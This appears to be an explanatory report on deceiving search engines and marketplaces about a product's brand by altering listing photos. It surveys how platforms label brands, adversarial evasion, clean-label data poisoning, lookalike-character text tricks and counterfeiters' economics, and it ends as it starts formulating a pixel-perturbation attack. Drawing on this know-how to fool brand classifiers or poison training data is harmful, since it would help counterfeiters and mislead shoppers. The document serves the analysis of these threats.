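# Deceiving search engines about a product's brand with altered images

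## How a product image gets filed under a brand

Search engines and online marketplaces hold billions of product listings, and several of the largest now use image recognition to identify products and their makers. A listing is one product offer online, made up of images, a title, a description, a price and data about the seller. In this report, deceiving a search engine about a brand means altering the photographs in a listing so that the software assigns the product to the wrong brand or fails to detect its brand. The subject combines two older ones. The first is adversarial images, which researchers have long studied and which are pictures altered to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. The second is search engine poisoning, the practice of manipulating what a search engine indexes or ranks so that users end up at the manipulator's pages or goods.

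Schneider and Apruzzese (2022) give a short example in *Concept-based Adversarial Attacks*. A seller of fashion articles runs a website. A search engine crawls it, automatically visiting the pages and collecting their contents, and then classifies the images by brand. The seller retouches the photographs to make the products more appealing to buyers, but not so much that buyers complain when the parcel arrives. The seller also wants the search engine to confuse the product with one from a well-known, expensive brand that many people search for.

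The example is hypothetical. Schneider and Apruzzese wrote that the engine "might" use image recognition to identify brands, and their own experiment used small standard images of clothing types and handwritten digits, with no brands. How realistic the scenario is depends on how search engines and marketplaces determine a product's brand.

### From upload to search result

For example, someone selling plain white trainers from a little-known maker photographs them and either fills in a marketplace's form or writes a product page on their own site.

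When a seller uses a separate site, the search engine still has to get the data. Google describes two main ways for the seller to provide it. The seller can put structured data, which is machine-readable labelling, in the page's code for Google's crawler to collect. The seller can also upload a product feed, a file listing the goods, to Google Merchant Center, the company's service for shops. Small sites can let Google build the feed from the crawled pages. Google may check the feed against the site. A seller needs Merchant Center to appear in the Shopping tab, but can appear in ordinary search results without it.

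The next stage is indexing, which stores the listing with labels and other data so that a search can find it. Shopify, whose software runs the online shops of millions of merchants, described this stage in unusual detail in 2025, in an account of its Global Catalogue. The system takes in more than 10 million product updates a day. Models place each product in a category and extract attributes such as colour, material, brand and model. Other software then looks for listings from different merchants that offer the same item. Some matches are simple, such as a shared product code, or the same title together with the same image. Others are based on looser similarity, and further models try to remove the incorrect ones.

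Shopify treats matches between listings as links in a network and puts all connected listings into one cluster, so if listing A matches B and B matches C, all three share a product identifier. It then merges their attributes into a single record that search and other services use. In principle, a photograph could therefore affect a product's brand without any model naming one, because a false link between the white trainers and a famous shoe could give both the same record. Shopify warns more generally that a single wrong link can create a large cluster of mismatched products.

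The last step is the search. If a shopper types a brand name and "white trainers", the software mostly compares words. eBay researchers Nulli, Orshulevich and colleagues (2026) write in *Adapting Vision-Language Models for E-commerce Understanding at Scale* that today's search works "primarily through matching the textual part of a listing". An image therefore affects typed searches mainly through the words that software has derived from it. If the shopper uploads a photo instead, image similarity matters much more.

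### Where the brand label comes from

Software can take a product's brand from the title, a brand field or structured data, a product code, the seller's account, or the image. Most of these are statements by the seller.

Google's *Brand [brand]*, a help page for merchants, explains how to declare a product's brand. Merchants must supply a brand for any product that clearly has one, in at most 70 characters, and should leave the field empty if they are unsure. A merchant who makes the goods and is their only seller can enter the shop's name. Google may also require a GTIN, the number encoded in a product's barcode, and an MPN, the number a manufacturer gives to a part or model. These codes are harder to fake than a typed brand name, since a genuine code belongs to a particular product. Google also wants the brand to be visible on the packaging or label and "not artificially added in the product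 image".

The brand assigned to a product can depend heavily on what the seller enters. In 2026 Shopify described how it groups variants of one product within a single shop when simple rules are not enough. A language model receives the shop's name, web domain and brand, along with product titles, web addresses and other fields, and returns a brand and a model name for every product. Shopify instructs the model to use the vendor field, which the merchant fills in, as "the primary signal". Shopify does not list photographs among the inputs to this step.

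This is a problem for the 2022 scenario, because a seller who wants to lie about a brand can simply type a false one. Altering the image makes sense only where software uses the photograph to fill an empty brand field, check the seller's text, or rank products by visual similarity.

### Getting a brand out of a picture

The scenario's search engine uses a brand classifier, a model that takes a product image and estimates the probability that it shows each brand on a fixed list. The most probable brand becomes the label. During training, the model learns to use whatever features separate one brand's photographs from another's, which may be the stitching, the shape of a sole or the studio background. Unless its designers add an "other" category, the classifier must label the unknown maker's trainers as one of the listed brands.

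A logo detector finds the logos in an image, usually marking each with a box, and names the brands they belong to. It can't identify the brand of a product that shows no logo, and a logo in the picture may not belong to the product's maker, as when a phone case is photographed on another company's phone.

Text recognition turns lettering in the image into characters, which software can then compare with a list of brand names. It suits boxes, bottles and labels.

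The fourth method compares the image with products already in the catalogue, using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text so that similar items lie close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The system finds the nearest stored products and can copy their details, including the brand. Because an embedding summarises the whole picture, a small logo may barely change it. *Bridging Modality Gaps in e-Commerce Products via Vision-Language Alignment* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mostly white tote bag with Coca-Cola and Paris Olympics emblems in the middle, which similarity search tends to match to generic white tote bags.

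Newer systems often use a vision-language model for the whole task. It takes images and text together and answers in text. One part of the model converts the picture into vectors that the language part can process alongside words, and the language part generates an answer piece by piece. Such a model can use a logo, lettering, the shape of the product and the seller's title at once, and its answer is not limited to a fixed list of brands. It can also produce a plausible attribute that is wrong.

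When a single model handles both a photograph and the seller's text, the text affects how it interprets the photograph. Nulli and colleagues tested models on predicting the attributes of fashion items, with and without the title and category. One of their better models scored 60.1% without that text and 68.5% with it. The test covered attributes in general, with no separate figure for brands.

### Systems in use

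Pailitao is the visual search service on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace. A shopper uploads a photo and gets similar products back. *Pailitao-MMSearch* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the service that runs over billions of active listings and serves tens of millions of users a day. An encoder combines each product's image, title and structured attributes, including its brand, into one vector, which the system then reduces to three codes. To get the first code, the system finds the nearest match to the vector in a table of 8,192 reference vectors and records its number. It then subtracts that reference vector and repeats the process on the remainder with a second table, then a third. This allows about 550 billion combinations. The codes run from coarse to fine, so products with the same first code belong to the same broad group. On average, about 24 products share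 all three codes, and a separate embedding tells them apart.

When the system receives a photo, the model generates codes and an embedding, and the system fetches products close to them. The photo does not set a brand label, because the brand is already in the stored product data. A seller could still benefit from a photo that the model places near a famous brand's goods, because shoppers who upload pictures of those goods would then see the seller's item, whether or not it is correctly labelled. Lookalike products with unaltered photos benefit in the same way.

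Pailitao's model is better at finding the right group of similar products than at identifying the exact product. In an offline test, it had to recover a product's three codes from information such as its caption, attributes and embeddings. It got the first code right 74.78% of the time and all three right 2.10% of the time. Even so, in live tests on the part of the app that shows items similar to a shopper's photo, the value of transactions rose by 3.67% when the model proposed candidates and by 9.94% when it ranked them. Across Pailitao as a whole, the gains were 1.02% and 0.25% respectively.

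eBay comes closer to the scenario. Zhang and colleagues, who work there, built a vision-language model called OPAL that takes the seller's main photo and writes a title and a set of item specifics, such as "Brand: Nike". The form arrives already filled in, and the seller reviews it. Here the image does set the brand label, unless the seller changes it. The review step is a guard against honest mistakes, and it does nothing about a seller who is pleased with the wrong answer.

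Most of the work on OPAL went into stopping the model from making things up. Ordinary listings contain details that no photo can confirm, such as a shoe size or "SHIP FAST", and a model trained on them learns to guess. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a larger model to strip those details from the training text, leaving about 890,000 pairs of images and descriptions. They then added some 800,000 invented conversations about the products and a final round of training on the model's own errors. On a test set of 100,000 items, the best version scored 0.52 on a 0-to-1 scale that penalizes both wrong and missed attributes, compared with 0.45 for the same model trained on the raw listings. These scores understate quality somewhat, since many items have several acceptable descriptions. OPAL also beat eBay's similarity-based system in an offline comparison, where a large model used as a judge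 rated OPAL's output better 60% of the time.

These are laboratory results, but eBay's live tools do similar work. eBay says that its simplified mobile listing process starts from photos and a title and uses "image match and inference" to suggest product details and categories. According to *Magical Listing Revisited*, a review on the trade blog Value Added Resource, the original tool could not identify an item from a picture alone, so sellers had to type a title first. In the newer version, AI agents create the title, category and item specifics, and eBay has made it the default for new and returning sellers who use its US apps. Shopifreaks' *eBay promotes its AI listing tools as leveling the field* (2026) reports that when the same reviewer, Liz Morton, tried the tool on a mousepad with a sea turtle on it, the tool identified the mousepad as a ceramic plaque and then as a refrigerator magnet,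 and the mistake spread to the title, category and item specifics. Nobody had tried to deceive the tool. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how one wrong reading of a photo becomes searchable text.

Shopify's Global Catalogue uses images mostly to fill in missing product details. Merchants sometimes put the brand in the title and leave the brand field blank, and some key attributes appear only in a picture. Vision-language models extract what they can from titles and images, using 40 million model calls a day. Shopify uses the results in its search, recommendations and AI shopping assistants, which compare, recommend or buy products for users. Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, built its own extraction platform partly because its earlier text-only methods missed details shown only in product photos.

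Google's system is the largest, and its use of images to assign brands is the hardest to determine. In *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually*, Stein and Rincon (2025) report that Google's Shopping Graph, its database of products on sale, has more than 50 billion listings, over 2 billion of which are refreshed every hour. They write that Google's conversational search combines its image search tools with its Gemini models to analyse pictures in detail, including secondary objects. Their account covers how Google interprets shoppers' searches, but does not establish that Google assigns brands to sellers' listings from their photographs.

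Marketplaces can use this kind of recognition for enforcement as well as search. Nulli and colleagues also trained models to compile brands, warning labels and ingredients from all the photos in a listing, so that eBay can verify products and match them against recalls. On a 0-to-100 score that again penalises both errors and omissions, a model without special training got 25.5 from the main image alone and 44.8 from all the photos, and the best specially trained model reached 58.8. Marketplaces also screen images for logos that infringe trademarks. If a marketplace uses one model's output for both search and enforcement, a seller who gets a cheap bag recognised as a luxury one also draws the attention of whoever looks for fakes.

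Companies mostly do not disclose how much weight they give images relative to text. Google tells site owners that it uses "computer vision algorithms", an image's alternative text and the page's contents to understand what the image shows, and that file names give "very light clues", but it publishes no weights. Zhang and colleagues pool all attributes into one score, so the error rate for brands is unknown. The weighting would show in a conflict, such as when the brand field for the white trainers holds the small maker's name but the system identifies a famous brand in the photograph. Shopify's instruction to rely first on the vendor field would favour the small maker, at least when Shopify groups products within a shop. Google, eBay and Alibaba have not published a comparable rule, as far as is known.

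## Claiming a brand, hiding a brand and other forms of deception

Schneider and Apruzzese call their fashion seller's trick "search engine poisoning", a term they take from Leontiadis, Moore and Christin's *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (2014). Leontiadis and his colleagues tracked how unlicensed online pharmacies got customers through other people's websites. A criminal breaks into a site that already ranks well, such as a university's. When someone searches for a drug and clicks on the university's page, the hacked server forwards the browser to an illegal pharmacy, often through an intermediary called a traffic broker. Some servers forward only visitors who arrive from a search engine with drug terms in their query, so the site's own staff may notice nothing.

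Other criminals used the same method to spread malware. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) analyzed one such campaign, which affected over 5,000 web domains and drew over 81,000 visits. Leontiadis and colleagues collected more than 5 million Google results between April 2010 and September 2013, mainly for 218 drug queries. Search-redirection attacks made up around 30% of results in late 2010 and nearly 60% in late 2012, before their share fell slightly.

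The fashion seller uses its own page, without breaking into anything, and the link leads where it should, but the search engine's record of what the page shows is false. The two schemes share only the aim of winning visitors by manipulating a search engine.

### Live images, training data and hidden characters

Security researchers call the fashion seller's method evasion. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) defines it as modifying the inputs to an already trained model, as opposed to corrupting its training data, which is called data poisoning. The seller's trick is therefore "search engine poisoning" but not "data poisoning". Schneider and Apruzzese assume that their attacker cannot alter the training data, and remark that one who could would poison it instead.

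Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how data poisoning can work even when every training label is correct. The attacker chooses a target image *t*, which the model should later get wrong, and a base image *b* from the class it should be mistaken for. The attacker then computes a poison image

*p* = argminₓ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖²

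where *f* gives the network's internal representation of an image just before its final layer. The first term moves the poison image close to the target in that representation. The second keeps it looking like the base image, and β sets how much this matters. A person therefore labels it correctly as, say, a dog. When the network retrains, it shifts its boundary to put this image among the dogs, and a nearby fish ends up there too.

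When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layer, one poison image was enough in all 1,099 trials. When they retrained the whole network, they needed about 50, and the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time. The attacker also had to know the model's parameters. In the brand case, the poison images would be correctly labelled photographs of a famous shoe, and the seller could then use an unaltered picture of their own white trainers. The two methods overlap when a marketplace trains on its sellers' listings, as eBay did for OPAL, because a photograph altered to fool the current model may become training data for the next one.

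Altered text can also deceive search engines, because computers store each character as a number, and different numbers can produce the same shape on screen, as with the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) copied 100 articles from Simple English Wikipedia, rewrote them with lookalike letters, invisible characters and similar changes, and had Google and Bing index the copies. They measured hiding, where an ordinary query fails to find the page, and surfacing, where a query with the same altered characters does find it. Google handled two kinds of invisible character but not the other changes, and Bing treated every version as different text. Lookalike letters and reversed character order also almost always changed which sources Bing's chatbot and Google's Bard cited.

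Spelling a brand name with lookalike characters would be a poor way to claim the brand, because shoppers will not find the listing by typing the name normally. They would have to copy the altered spelling from somewhere. This method suits hiding a brand much better, since buyers can still read the name. Search engines can also convert known lookalike characters to a standard form, but there is no comparable list of equivalent photographs.

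### Four aims

A seller might alter images for four different reasons, and each requires the software, the buyer and a human reviewer to see different things.

| Aim | What the software should record | What the buyer should see | What a reviewer should see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claiming a brand | A famous brand | An attractive product that matches the parcel | A normal product photo, or at worst a software mistake |
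| Hiding a brand | No brand, or an unknown one | The famous brand | Nothing, because no alert sends the listing to a reviewer |
| Pushing down a rival's listing | Something false about the rival's product | The attacker's product first and the rival's far below | An ordinary error with no trace of the attacker |
| Entering a wrong category | A category with looser rules or less competition | The product as it is | An honest filing mistake |

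*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes targeted attacks, which must produce a specific wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong answer. Claiming a brand is a targeted attack, while hiding one is untargeted and so generally easier, because it succeeds if the software records anything except the true brand.

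IRONSCALES, an email security company, describes a phishing email whose sender made the name "Squarespace" unreadable to text filters but showed the logo as an image, so recipients still recognised the brand. This is one company's account of one email, but it shows how software and people can get different information from the same message.

Pushing down a rival differs from the other deceptions because the attacker cannot edit the rival's photographs. Shafahi and colleagues use a similar case to explain why someone might poison training data. A retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails and cannot change those emails, but can send others that end up in the filter's training set. On a marketplace that merges matching listings, an attacker might instead upload a product designed to be matched with the rival's and so corrupt the shared record. Shopify's warning about wrong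 clusters concerns faulty links in general, and an attack of this kind remains hypothetical.

Schneider and Apruzzese's own experiment comes closest to the wrong-category case, since it made a network confuse types of clothing. They also argue that a visible change can be safer for the attacker than an invisible one. People suspect an attack and look for defences when software makes an absurd mistake on a clear photograph, but they are more likely to blame the software if the photograph is a little confusing.

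### Hard cases

Ordinary retouching, such as brightening the trainers and removing a crease, might accidentally lead a classifier to label them as a famous brand. This would not count as an adversarial example, which Gilmer and colleagues define as an input that an attacker has "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. Schneider and Apruzzese point out that intention would be hard to prove, since altering pictures of goods is normal in marketing. The platform has to correct the label whether or not the seller intended the mistake.

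Software can assign the wrong brand to an ordinary, unedited photograph of a lookalike shoe with no logo, because the shoe itself resembles the branded one. This falls outside a definition that requires an altered image. But a seller could also take thirty such photographs and upload the one that the software mislabels. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a similar "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and relies on the errors a model already makes. If the seller picks the photograph for that reason, it makes sense to count the choice as claiming a brand, even though the image is unaltered.

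When a counterfeiter copies a brand's official photograph to sell a fake, the software identifies the brand in the picture correctly, and the counterfeiter deceives the buyer rather than the software. Better image recognition does not help, because the picture shows the real product rather than the fake being sold.

Accessories and backgrounds are harder to classify. If the software assigns the phone maker's brand to a phone case although the listing names the case's real maker, this is an error. A logo in the background can cause the same error. *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021) reports tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which logos and lettering could override the object. The Qantas logo, for example, could make CLIP identify an aircraft as a kangaroo. Someone who photographs unbranded trainers beside a famous brand's shoebox might benefit from the same effect, with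 or without editing software. This is deception if the seller put the logo there to mislead the software, but a single photograph may not show that.

### Is this a real threat?

Gilmer and colleagues complained that research on small image changes had become an abstract game. They asked authors who claimed a security purpose to name at least one real system and a plausible attacker with a motive. Schneider and Apruzzese's scenario names the attacker and the motive but no particular search engine. For it to describe a real threat, five things have to be true:

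1. Photographs affect the brand label.
2. They can outweigh the other evidence about the brand.
3. An outsider can make an alteration that works on a hidden model.
4. Buyers and reviewers will not notice, or will not object.
5. The gain is larger than from cheaper tricks, after penalties.

Photographs affect product attributes on some platforms, including eBay and Shopify. However, a typed brand or product code may determine the brand before the photograph has any effect.

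Even where the photograph counts, it is rarely the only evidence. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. An attacker has to get past all of them. A seller has one advantage over a spammer because the seller also writes the product's title and could make it match the false image. But then the lie is in plain text, and the altered photograph only supports it. If the title is accurate, the search engine has to give the image more weight than the title for the deception to work.

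Phishing research suggests that changing only an image can make a large difference. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors that compare a page's logo and web address with those of known brands. On pages with misspelled addresses, one detector, Phishpedia, flagged about 68% with the original logos and about 18% with recoloured logos. These detectors rely on logos by design, so the result may not carry over to a catalogue that also uses titles and product codes. It also concerns hiding a brand, so it provides little evidence about claiming one.

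The attacker's lack of access to the model is a more technical obstacle. Most methods compute the alteration on a public model and rely on it transferring, or also working on the hidden one. Schneider and Apruzzese's altered clothing images fooled two other networks about as often as the one they were made on, but all three networks were small and worked on the same simple images. Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, note that few evasion studies check whether the images would work in real use, where they must survive compression, get past automatic detectors and look unaltered to people.

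eBay's listing tool shows sellers its suggested details immediately, so they can see whether an altered photograph has worked. Facebook's spam system is harder to probe because its early layers block mass attempts and its results do not come back immediately. It is unclear, though, whether the model behind a listing form also determines search results.

Whether people notice an altered image depends on the deceiver's aim. Hao, Diwan and colleagues, who altered logos to test phishing detectors, start from the observation that users can overlook large changes to a logo if its meaning survives. That helps someone hiding a brand. Buyers of fakes may even accept changes they notice, like the viewers in Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated boxing match, who put up with odd cropping because they want to see the fight.

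The problem with claiming a brand is that, if it works, the trainers appear to people who searched for the famous brand and can see that the shoes are something else. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar objection to altering a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. They point out that a person can review the photograph, and that the misreading makes this review more likely. A seller might still gain from shoppers who notice the difference and buy the cheaper shoes anyway.

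The hardest condition to meet is that altering an image must be easier than other ways of deceiving the search engine. Gilmer and colleagues compare subtly altering a stop sign, which takes expertise and may not work, with knocking the sign over. Similarly, a seller can type a false brand name or copy a genuine photograph, and someone hiding a logo can crop it out or cover it. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that came from adversarial examples. They also examined phishing pages that had left a security company's detector uncertain in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

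*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also reviewed supposedly real cases and found some in which the attack would not have achieved the attacker's goal, and others in which it was unclear who would want to carry it out. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that real intruders compute their alterations from a model's gradients, which indicate what changes would mislead it. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, and when Apruzzese and colleagues considered whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

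Simple tricks also become harder to use once platforms block them. Leontiadis and colleagues describe hacked websites as the alternative for businesses that could not buy search advertisements. When site owners cut the median time to clean up an infection from around 30 days to around 15, the criminals compromised more sites. Infected sites rose from about 1 per 100 search results in 2010 to nearly 4 by late 2012. If marketplaces get better at catching false brand names in text, some sellers may find altering the photograph worth the trouble.

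## What sellers and their rivals stand to gain

A seller has reason to alter a photograph only if the extra sales are worth the effort and the risk. The gain depends on how many people search by brand and how much a higher place in the results increases sales.

### What a place under a brand name is worth

Many searches name a brand. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, classified about 150 million terms that Americans type into Google. Makosiewicz, in *Almost Half of Google Searches Are Branded. Here’s Why That Matters*, reports that 36.9% of the terms contained the name of a company, product or trademark. These terms accounted for 45.7% of searches because people use them more often than others. Many of those people only want to reach a website such as YouTube, so their searches are no use to a shoe seller. Amazon's own figure is more relevant to shopping. Lui (2025), in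 *Amazon Ads launches reserve share of voice*, writes that one in five searches on Amazon includes a brand name.

Buyers also pay more for brands. Khodabandeh, Bondesson and colleagues (2026) note that research on products and physical shops has found that a good brand image raises what people will pay compared with similar goods, but that online shops have been studied much less. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014), a study of online shops selling counterfeit fashion, gives the example of a luxury handbag that retailed for $2,400. A copy cost as little as $20 to make and sold for $250, so buyers would pay over twelve times the production cost for something that only looked like the real bag. These prices are more than a decade old.

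The effect of search position is easier to measure. Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, searched Amazon for 3,237 popular keywords six times a day for about two months in 2022 and estimated sales from Amazon's public sales ranks. Moving up one place in the search results was associated with 0.36% more sales, or about 1.7% more for products whose average position was in the top five. Yu controlled for each product's recent sales, but a sudden rise in demand could still raise both search position and sales, so the true effect may be smaller.

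Random ordering avoids this problem. Expedia shuffled the hotels in about 30% of the searches in a dataset from 2012 and 2013. Using these searches, Greminger (2022), in *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings*, found that each place further down the list cut a hotel's chance of a click by about 0.19 percentage points on average. The average chance was about 4.3%, although this is inflated because the data leave out searches without any clicks. Cheap hotels lost more from a lower place than expensive ones did, which suggests that a cheap product has more to gain from a high place. But all of those hotels fitted what the traveller had asked for, and a cheap unbranded shoe does not fit a search for a famous brand in the same way.

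Recommendations also affect sales. *What's in the Box?* compares Amazon's American and Canadian sites. In the United States, Amazon often recommends alternatives to its Amazon Basics products in a box labelled "Similar item to consider", but in Canada it systematically does not. Products that appeared in the box in the United States but not in Canada sold 11% less in Canada as a result.

These three studies cover products that shoppers could already find. A false brand label might do more, because it could put a product into results where it would otherwise not appear, but none of the three measured that. Sellers spent $68.62 billion on Amazon's search advertising in 2025, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*, and that figure gives a rough idea of the value of being seen.

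### Sellers of generic goods

A false brand label would get the seller of plain white trainers more views, but the seller probably couldn't charge the brand's price, since shoppers can see that the shoes are something else. The profit would have to come from selling more pairs at the usual margin.

Shoppers who type a brand name also tend to want that brand. In a trial that Lui describes, shoppers clicked on 3.5% to 4.1% of the ads that brands placed at the top of searches for their own names. The median for ordinary product ads is 0.67%, according to WisePPC's *What Amazon Sponsored Products Metrics Actually Look Like in 2026*. The comparison is loose because the two kinds of ad differ in format and position, but it suggests that many of these shoppers would scroll past the white trainers. This could hurt the seller later, because Amazon's ranking takes sales into account.

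This seller may also have a lawful business to lose. Realtid's *Trenden kostar miljarder* describes the growing trade in "dupes", products that imitate a famous item without using its name or logo. The law protects trademarks, logos and registered designs but seldom a product's general shape, so a maker can often copy the shape of a famous shoe and compete openly. A seller who then tricks a search engine into listing the shoe under the famous brand gives the brand owner grounds for complaint that the shoe alone did not.

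### Counterfeiters

The standard estimate of the counterfeit trade comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Union's intellectual property office (EUIPO). The OECD's *Global trade in fake goods reached USD 467 billion* (2025) gives that total for 2021, the latest year with data. The OECD's *The real cost of counterfeits is higher than you think* (2025) puts the share of world trade at 2.3%. Clothing, footwear and leather goods made up 62% of the fakes that authorities seized, and about 65% of seizures involved small parcels and mail, which is how online orders usually travel.

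More recent figures cover only seizures. etailment's *EU-Plagiate 2025* (2026) reports that EU authorities seized more than 196 million fake items in 2025, about 67% more than the year before, worth an estimated €6.3 billion at retail. EUIPO cautions that the rise could come from more counterfeiting or more checks.

In an EUIPO survey that Realtid cites, 13% of Europeans said they had knowingly bought a fake in the past year, as did 26% of those aged 15 to 24. A counterfeiter needs to be easy for these buyers to find, but can sell to them without convincing them that the product is genuine.

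Wang and colleagues obtained unusually detailed figures on one counterfeit Chanel shop, which had left its visitor statistics open to the public. The shop received 93,509 visits in July and August 2014 and took about one order for every 151 visits, or about 620 orders. If everything it sold had the same margin as the $250 bag, it would have made about $140,000 before shipping, hosting and marketing costs. The real figure was probably lower, because the researchers estimated orders from the shop's order numbers, which it also issued to people who never paid.

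Losses on the way to the customer were small. Wang and colleagues collected about 279,000 shipping records from a supplier of fakes. Authorities had seized about 4,000 of the orders in China and 15,000 at their destination, around one in fifteen overall, which a seller who pays $20 per bag can absorb.

Shops selling fakes wanted search engines to connect them with the brand they copied. When Wang and colleagues typed "cheap louis vuitton" into Google, seven of the ten results led to such shops. For the five worst-affected groups of search terms, most of them built around a single brand, between 31% and 42% of the top 100 results led to such shops at some point. The shops depended on this traffic, and their orders fell when they became less visible in search.

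But the people who protect the brand can search for its name too. Brand owners usually hire law firms or specialist companies such as MarkMonitor to look for fakes, and these firms can easily find a product filed under the brand. Counterfeiters in the study could accept being found because their shops were disposable. A new web domain cost a few dollars, while the legal process to seize one cost 50 to 100 times as much. One campaign could run over ninety shops selling thirty brands.

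Marketplaces are different because the platform can check a listing before any buyer sees it, and an account with a sales history and good reviews takes time to replace. If the software recognises a luxury brand in the photograph, the platform's reviewers may find the listing before any customers do. Many counterfeiters therefore prefer to hide the brand and need to attract buyers in other ways, such as links from social media or coded descriptions.

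### Affiliates, scam shops and rivals

An affiliate earns a commission for sending shoppers to someone else's shop. Wang and colleagues describe this arrangement in the illegal trade in medicines and pirated software, where a central programme builds the sites, takes payments and ships the goods, and independent affiliates bring in visitors. They found what they call anecdotal evidence that the trade in luxury fakes worked differently, with separate marketing campaigns hiring other firms to handle payment and delivery. An affiliate has a strong reason to claim a brand because it is paid for sales but does not have to deal with returns or complaints.

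A scam shop takes the money and sends nothing or something worthless, so it cares even less whether the parcel matches the photograph. Many of the shops in the 2014 study did send copies. The researchers ordered from 16 shops and received 12 copies of low to medium quality. A scam shop has little use for an altered image because it can simply copy the brand's own photograph. It would need to alter the photograph only if the platform was blocking copied ones, to disguise the copying.

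Rivals have the weakest incentive to attack. Suppose an attacker made a competitor's shoes vanish from a recommendation box, and the competitor lost 11% of its sales, as in the Canadian comparison. The lost customers would spread across all the remaining products, so the attacker would gain only some of them but bear the whole cost and risk. The gain could be substantial in a market with two leading products, but would be close to nothing in one with hundreds of similar trainers. An attacker might instead get the competitor's shoes filed under a luxury brand, so that the platform treats them as suspected fakes. This could do far more damage than a lower ranking, but it remains hypothetical.

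### Cheaper ways to reach the same buyers

Typing the brand name into a listing's title is free, but anyone, including the brand owner, can then find the listing with an ordinary search. A stolen photograph is also free and suits counterfeiters and scam shops, but a generic seller who used one would face returns from customers who expected the famous shoe.

Advertising is the legal alternative, and it is cheap enough to reduce the incentive to deceive search engines. Amazon auctions places in its search results. Sellers bid on keywords and pay only when someone clicks. Yu found a median winning bid of $1.11 in 2022. In late 2026, WisePPC, which manages advertising for Amazon sellers, reported a median price of $0.67 per click on its American accounts. Across all its accounts, 6.56% of clicks led to an order, which implies about $10 per order. Ad Badger, a competing firm, reports $0.72 per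 click and an 8.6% order rate for clothing, or $8.37 per order. Both firms' clients manage their ads actively, so other sellers may pay more.

Ads on searches for a famous brand may be harder to get. Amazon now lets brands reserve the top advertising space on searches for their own names at a fixed price. In a trial, Lui writes, participating brands' share of that space rose from 62.7% to 99.3%, and their sales from ad clicks rose by 143%. These are Amazon's own marketing figures, from a test with just over 15 advertisers, but they suggest that other advertisers had been getting a good part of the space before.

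### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a false brand label brings the white trainers 50,000 extra views a month. If 2% of those views lead to a click and 2% of the clicks lead to a purchase, the seller gets 1,000 more clicks and 20 more orders. At a margin of $30 per pair, the seller earns an extra $600 a month.

The assumed click rate is higher than in the advertising data and the assumed purchase rate is lower, so the differences roughly cancel out. At WisePPC's median rates, 50,000 views would produce about 22 orders, and at Ad Badger's clothing rates about 16. Both sets of rates come from ads that sellers had matched to what shoppers were looking for, so a mislabelled shoe would probably do worse.

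Now suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that the platform notices and closes the account. If the account is worth $10,000 because of its reviews and regular customers, the expected loss is $1,000 and the seller is $400 worse off on average. The deception would pay only if the risk were below 6%. If the account is new and worth $200, the expected loss is $20 and the seller gains $580 on average. This seller would profit in the first month even if closure were certain.

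An established seller could get the same 20 orders honestly through advertising for about $170 to $200, at $8 to $10 per order. The label saves the seller that amount. On that basis, the risk would have to be below about 2% for the label to be worthwhile.

The same method shows why counterfeiters differ over which label they want. Suppose the fake handbag has a margin of $230, so 20 orders bring in $4,600. Assume that the seller has a 60% chance of losing the account if the listing is filed under the luxury brand, and that hiding the brand lowers this to 10% but also halves the orders.

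| Product and label | Net gain per month, account worth $10,000 | Net gain per month, account worth $200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain trainers, filed under a famous brand | −$400 | +$580 |
| Fake bag, filed under the luxury brand | −$1,400 | +$4,480 |
| Fake bag, brand hidden | +$1,300 | +$2,280 |

Counterfeiters with valuable accounts do better by hiding the brand, while those with disposable accounts, like the shops that Wang and colleagues studied, do better by being found under it. If the marketplace blocks recognised luxury goods before they go on sale, however, listings recognised as the brand bring in nothing, and even a counterfeiter with a disposable account has to hide the logo.

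## Small pixel changes that make a classifier read another brand

The seller of plain white trainers can make the extra $600 a month only if software identifies a little-known maker's shoe as a famous brand. In Schneider and Apruzzese's scenario, the seller retouches the picture in ways a person could notice. Most research on adversarial images instead looks for computed changes too small for buyers to notice, called adversarial perturbations.

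### Computing the change

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, that run from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide these by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. Call the photograph *x*, the change *δ*, the brand classifier *f* and the famous brand *t*. Claiming the brand then becomes an optimisation problem:

minimise ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*), with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*

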